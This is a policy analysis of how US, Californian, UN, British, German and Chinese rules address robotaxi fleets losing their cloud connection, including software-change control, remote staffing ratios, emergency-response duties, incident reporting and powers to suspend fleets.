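A realistic outage drill at rush hour would cause the harm it was meant to prevent, so the worst conditions will always be the least tested. No robotaxi operator is known to have published the results of a large outage drill, so public evidence of how a driverless fleet behaves without its cloud layer still comes from accidental outages.

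## What regulators require of fleet operators

California comes closest to requiring an outage drill. A company that wants to run driverless cars there has to describe how it tests its incident plans, and California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lists simulations, dry runs and tabletop exercises as examples. The company doesn't have to disconnect a real fleet or publish the results.

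Most vehicle law deals with one vehicle at a time and has only partly adapted to fleets that share a cloud layer. How far each regime has adapted depends partly on whether it requires operators to show that they can handle a citywide outage, and whether it treats a change to an algorithm in the cloud as a change to the vehicle.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | City-wide outage | Changed cloud algorithm |
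|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Recall and crash-reporting powers in force; no standard for automated driving | No proof required | Not a change to the vehicle, though a resulting defect could lead to a recall |
| California | New rules adopted in April 2026; a further law applies from July 2028 | The company describes its plans for a lost link | Not among the changes that need approval |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | In force since 2021 in countries that apply them | Covered only as the result of an attack | Counts only if it changes software in the vehicle |
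| Great Britain | Act passed in 2024; full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 | Depends on later regulations | Depends on later regulations |
| Germany | Law in force since 2021 | Each vehicle must cope with a lost link; no test for a fleet | Probably not a change |
| China | National standard in drafting | The draft covers each vehicle's own response | No public answer |

### Approval before deployment

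The US government does not approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and none of those standards yet covers how well a computer drives. The Trump administration is working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that in September the Department of Transportation promised an advance notice of proposed rulemaking on performance standards. The department would use that notice only to gather comments and would still have to issue a proposal and a final rule, so a binding standard is probably years away.

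California issues permits to robotaxi companies. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to drive at least 50,000 test miles across its intended operational design domain and submit a description of its safety case. A company that carries passengers must also meet the Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which the new rules leave unchanged, according to Inside Global Tech (2026).

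A 50,000-mile test can reveal common driving faults, but it provides almost no evidence about an event that happens to a fleet once every few years, because Waymo's whole fleet now drives that far in just over two hours. The safety case therefore matters more. The California DMV asks for a description of how the evidence supports the safety case, not for the evidence itself, which its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) calls "highly technical and voluminous".

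The application requires the company to have a redundant communications network and to describe what its cars can do when the link fails or degrades, and what its staff do once a car has stopped. The company must also explain how a car with a failing driving system moves out of the traffic lanes "to the extent practicable". It could answer all of these questions by considering only a single car. The safety case may include the expected fleet size, but the application does not require the company to address whether the same answers hold when every car loses its link in the same minute.

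German law sets stricter requirements for the individual vehicle. If the vehicle loses its radio link, or someone gains unauthorised access to that link, the vehicle must put itself into a minimal risk condition, which the law defines as standing still in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and the authorities of each state approve the area where it may drive. The area approval would be a natural time to assess what 500 vehicles would do on the same ring road, but the law doesn't require this assessment.

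Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes between the company responsible for how a vehicle drives and the licensed operator responsible for journeys with nobody in charge on board. The operator has to detect and respond to problems during a journey. That duty appears to cover a fleet-wide outage, although ministers still have to set the details in regulations. The Act also creates a permit for passenger services, and ministers have to consult affected emergency services and road authorities before granting one.

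A UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving in January 2026, and the forum that adopts such rules was due to vote on it in June. The regulation would require a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and reports from vehicles in service. If adopted in June, it would normally take effect in early 2027.

### Control of software changes

California requires a company to get an amended permit for certain listed changes, including a new type of road, a new area, a new vehicle model, different operating hours and an increase of more than 15 mph in maximum speed. Changes to software or fleet size are not on the list. Waymo's August 2025 software release, which made cars pull away from stopped school buses too early, would not have needed approval under these rules unless it also made one of the listed changes.

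Leaving ordinary releases off the list of changes that need an application helps avoid delays to safety fixes. The DMV has 30 business days just to tell a company whether its application is complete. Waymo's school bus hotfix reached every car in 12 days, but if it had needed an application, it could still have been waiting after six weeks. Companies must also certify that they will update their software when safety requires it and keep their maps current.

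The DMV has even less control over a dispatch algorithm. The rules define the automated driving system as the hardware and software that perform the "dynamic driving task", which excludes trip scheduling and the choice of destinations and waypoints, the jobs a dispatch algorithm does. If the algorithm learned to send twice as many cars down riskier roads, the driving system would be legally unchanged.

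The rules partly cover the cloud layer. Their definition of cybersecurity includes backend logistics, and the safety case has to address operational safety. A careful company would describe its dispatcher in the safety case. The DMV could also act if the dispatcher's choices created an unreasonable risk, but only after it found out about them.

UN Regulation 156 has the most detailed rules on software updates. The manufacturer must run an audited process that records each update, identifies which vehicles it suits and assesses whether it affects anything in the vehicle's approval. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority before sending the update. The regulation counts a change of configuration parameters as an update, so it can cover a self-adapting algorithm on board the vehicle. The process wouldn't apply to a dispatching algorithm that runs in a data centre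 and sends the vehicle only a destination, even if the algorithm adjusted its parameters 1,000 times a day.

UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, includes in its list of threats an attack that stops a backend server from providing services that vehicles rely on. A manufacturer therefore has to consider losing its servers to an intruder. The regulation is not meant to address the same loss when the cause is an expired certificate or a bad configuration file, although the effect on vehicles on the road would be the same.

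US federal law doesn't require companies to get approval for updates before releasing them. A company that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and remedy it, even if the remedy is an over-the-air update. Waymo's faults became public through these reports. It isn't clear whether NHTSA could treat a bad dispatch rule as a vehicle defect, since dispatch software runs outside the vehicle, though the agency could argue that the cars depend on it.

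### Remote staffing

California asks a company to explain how it assigns requests for remote assistance and how it decides how many agents it needs at a given time. Agents need a valid driving licence and training for each kind of request, and the company has to state the average and maximum latency in its safety case. The DMV sets no minimum number of agents, so a company could comply with a staffing plan based on typical demand if the DMV accepted it.

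State Senator Dave Cortese's bill, SB 1246, originally required one remote driver or assistant for every three vehicles, and a later draft changed this to one for every five, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Waymo has about 70 people on duty, whereas a fleet of 3,000 cars would need 1,000 under the first ratio and 600 under the second.

The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that a fixed ratio ignores how often cars ask for help and treats remote driving and remote advice as the same job. The earlier example of 800 cars in a blackout supports the objection, though not entirely. By its formula, no queue forms as long as

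cars per agent ≤ 1 + Z ÷ S

where Z is the driving time between questions and S is the time an answer takes. With a question every 3 minutes and one-minute answers, each agent can serve four cars. One agent for every three cars would have prevented the queue, while one for every five would have left each car standing for two minutes per question. With a question every 15 minutes, an agent can serve 16 cars, and most of the people that either ratio requires would have nothing to do.

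The legislature dropped the ratio before Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026. Most of the law takes effect on 1 July 2028. Companies will need enough communications capacity for the "maximum number of concurrent" remote sessions. That could mean a line for every car or only enough lines for the busiest hour a company expects, and the lines are useless without staff to answer them. A California State Assembly analysis describes a stronger version of the bill that required enough staff for remote helpers to respond immediately to all calls and incidents. Legal 500's summary of the signed law doesn't mention that requirement.

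Germany requires a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously, and the law sets no limit on how many vehicles one person may supervise. But when a vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, the supervisor has to contact its passengers without delay. If 100 vehicles stop together, ten supervisors who spend three minutes on each call will need half an hour to contact everyone. That would be hard to describe as "without delay", so the duty indirectly limits how few supervisors an operator can employ.

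The nearest thing to a US federal rule on remote staff is a bill covering trucks, the BUILD America 250 Act. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) reports that a House committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May, though the article's title wrongly says the full House passed it. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* reports that remote staff who perform the driving task would need commercial licences and would have to work in the United States. These requirements would not regulate how many remote staff are on duty.

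### Response to emergencies

After the San Francisco blackout, California's DMV and Public Utilities Commission said they were looking into the incident. In response to the commission's questions, Waymo released the stoppage figures it had first withheld. Neither agency is known to have published a conclusion.

The DMV wrote most of its new rules before the blackout, though they are sometimes presented as a response to it. It opened the formal comment period on its proposed text in April 2025 and closed comments on a revised version on 18 December, two days before the blackout. Only one more round of changes followed, in January and February 2026.

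Some of the rules, however, do address problems from the blackout. Since 1 July 2026, robotaxi companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. During the blackout, dispatchers' calls to Waymo's hotline averaged about five minutes, most of it on hold. Each car must also have a two-way voice link so that a firefighter next to it can talk to someone who knows its situation.

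Officials can also mark an area for cars to leave or avoid. In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the California DMV tells the public that cars may not enter such an area and that those inside must leave. The regulation is weaker because it gives the company two minutes to send its fleet the instruction but sets no deadline for the cars to leave. The DMV adopted this wording after commenters objected that an earlier draft went beyond state law.

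The order to leave an area reaches the vehicles over the operator's own connection. When Cruise lost contact with its fleet in 2022, it could have received such an order but not relayed it to the vehicles. The rule is useful for a fire in one street but does little when the cloud layer fails.

SB 1246 deals with that failure more directly. In a fleet-wide emergency or system failure, a company will have to tell local authorities immediately where its vehicles are and what condition they are in, and send technicians to any it can't recover remotely. Conklin (2026) pointed out on behalf of California's cities, in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, that companies had no duty to provide help on the scene before this law. A company that has lost contact with its cars would have to work from their last known positions, which are still useful.

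The deadline for technicians to arrive is less certain. An early version of the bill allowed ten minutes, and a later one allowed 20 minutes in at least 90% of cases. The signed law says companies must dispatch technicians immediately. A ten-minute limit would be hard to meet for 100 cars at once, since the technicians would be stuck in the same traffic. Cities will be able to seek up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks emergency operations for more than 30 minutes.

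Federal officials have so far relied on pressure. In July, NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of vehicles interfering with first responders and told them to make fixing the problem a priority. Later that month, Representative Kevin Mullin unveiled a bill on robotaxis during emergencies (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*). It would require a round-the-clock hotline, standard response guides and an NHTSA rule within two years. According to Legal 500, the bill is unlikely to advance in this Congress, though it could become part of a later transport bill.

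### Incident reporting

NHTSA's 2021 standing order requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. It doesn't require a report when a car blocks a traffic lane for two hours without a crash. A fleet stop like the one in Wuhan could therefore not appear in the federal crash data if other drivers avoided the cars.

California's DMV has replaced disengagement reports with reports on system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles, which are more relevant to fleets. Disengagement reports recorded every time a test car left autonomous mode, even as a harmless precaution, and the DMV concluded that they gave little insight into safety.

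However, the definition of an immobilised vehicle may exclude most of the stopped cars in a backlog. The California DMV explains the term by referring to "manual intervention", meaning that a person drives the car or a remote driver supports it. If a stop counts only when somebody intervenes, the San Francisco blackout would have produced at most 64 reports of immobilised cars, because the other 1,500 or so long stops ended when the cars drove on by themselves. From 2028, SB 1246 will require separate records of how companies respond to fleet-wide failures, and the DMV will publish quarterly statistics for each company.

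Since July, police have also been able to issue a notice of a traffic violation directly to the manufacturer, which must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). These notices may help the DMV spot a shared fault sooner, since several notices for the same mistake in different cities are a strong sign of one.

German law requires a vehicle's keeper to store data on operating faults, including the connection's latency and bandwidth and any commands the vehicle received from outside. Similar records from Wuhan could have shown whether Baidu's cars lost their connection or followed a mistaken command, a question nobody has publicly answered. Great Britain makes it a crime for a company to withhold certain safety information or give misleading information.

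### Power to restrict or stop a fleet

The DMV can reduce the number of cars a company runs in an area, shorten their hours, keep them off certain roads or require a person on board. It normally gives 30 days' notice, but it can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", as it did when it took Waymo off California's freeways in November 2026. The company can then ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, and the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

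An imminent hazard is a substantial likelihood that someone will be severely injured, or that a severe injury will get worse, before an investigation can finish. Cars that only hold up traffic might not meet this definition, but a fleet that repeatedly delays ambulances probably would, because the delays could make existing injuries worse.

The California DMV may also immediately suspend vehicles under an open NHTSA recall of their driving system, a power it has used less visibly, if at all. Waymo's November freeway recall covered its entire fleet and had no final remedy, so the DMV could arguably have stopped every Waymo car in the state. It sensibly limited its action to freeways, since suspending the whole service would have ended many trips with no sign of this danger.

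NHTSA does not issue operating permits, so it cannot suspend them. It can investigate, press a company to recall its vehicles, order a recall if the company refuses, and go to court. These powers work well for a defect that needs a remedy, but they are slow to address an immediate problem such as a fleet stopped in the road. The British and German authorities, like California, can suspend or withdraw their approvals.

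### China's freeze after Wuhan

Chinese authorities suspended new robotaxi licences for the whole industry in April 2026, after one company's outage in Wuhan, and called for a full safety review of every operator. The review finished in late June, and some cities had begun to issue permits again by 23 July, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

That timetable comes largely from people Bloomberg didn't name because they weren't authorized to speak. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the sector, didn't answer Bloomberg's questions. S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* also reports a nationwide halt, but its public summary cites no source and puts the number of stopped cars at "dozens", well below the police figure of more than 100. The freeze almost certainly happened, since share prices and company plans changed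 in response, but its exact terms are less certain.

The evidence that permits have returned is stronger. The driving-technology company Momenta announced a licence for trials in Shenzhen, where the city government had lowered the barriers to entry and changed its rules to explore opening the whole city to robotaxis. In Wuhan, residents had been posting videos of Baidu's cars, some with safety drivers inside, since early July.

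Neither the authorities nor the companies have said publicly what the review tested. It may have involved only paperwork, or it may equally have required each operator to show how its cars behave when they lose their connection to the cloud. That requirement would make the review the most relevant safety check any government has carried out on these fleets.

National rules for highly automated driving were still being drafted in July. The June draft would require a reasonable local strategy when communication fails, which would improve on a rule that allows any stop. But a strategy that is reasonable for one car may not be reasonable for 100, and published accounts of the draft don't mention a limit for the fleet.

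### The argument over federal rules

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and once advised NHTSA, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and to require backup capacity for a catastrophic failure. The Cyprus Mail reported after the blackout that she and Philip Koopman argue operators should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman would also require operators to prove they can handle an earthquake.

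In a March letter to the head of NHTSA, Senator Markey asked the agency to investigate remote assistance at all the companies that use it (Markey, 2026). He accepts that remote helpers aren't inherently unsafe and may be an important safeguard, but he objects that companies won't disclose how often their cars need them and that practices vary widely. In an investigation, NHTSA could legally compel the companies to provide the figures, which Markey could not do through his own letters to them.

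Operators mostly argue for a single set of rules that leaves the engineering to them. Tesla said a federal framework would save lives and help US manufacturing, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. The industry's trade association praised California's new rules for offering a "clear, workable path" to deployment, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. Companies had persuaded the DMV to adopt the industry's definitions of remote staff, and the DMV dropped a plan to make truck operators list every route because other commenters objected.

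Regulators have good technical reasons to be flexible. Fleets change quickly, and a rule written for today's cars can become useless or harmful. Waymo's cars made confirmation checks at traffic lights that were out, a precaution that suited a small fleet but contributed to a jam when the fleet was larger. If a regulator had required those checks, Waymo would have needed the regulator's permission to fix them.

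That argument works against rules that fix a method, such as a staffing ratio, but is much weaker against rules that require a result. A regulator could ask an operator to show that no more than 20 of its 500 cars would be in traffic lanes ten minutes after the cloud failed, and let the operator choose between more staff, better software and more places to stop. Koopman's earthquake test is closer to this kind of rule than to a staffing ratio. The size threshold is also easy to defend. California already makes a company apply again to raise its cars' top speed by 20 mph, but lets it grow from 800 cars to 1,600 without an application. In the earlier example, that growth left 800 more cars standing in the road.

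The leading federal bill on driverless cars, the SELF DRIVE Act, would give operators a single national framework. A House panel advanced it by 12 votes to 11, and it was still pending in June. The version introduced in February would stop states from passing laws that "prohibit in whole or in part" the sale or introduction of automated driving systems, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026). That wording might invalidate California's permits. The bill would require NHTSA to set national safety standards by September 2027. If the agency missed that deadline, as it often has with other rules, operators could run their fleets for some years without a state permit or a federal test of what the fleets do in an outage.
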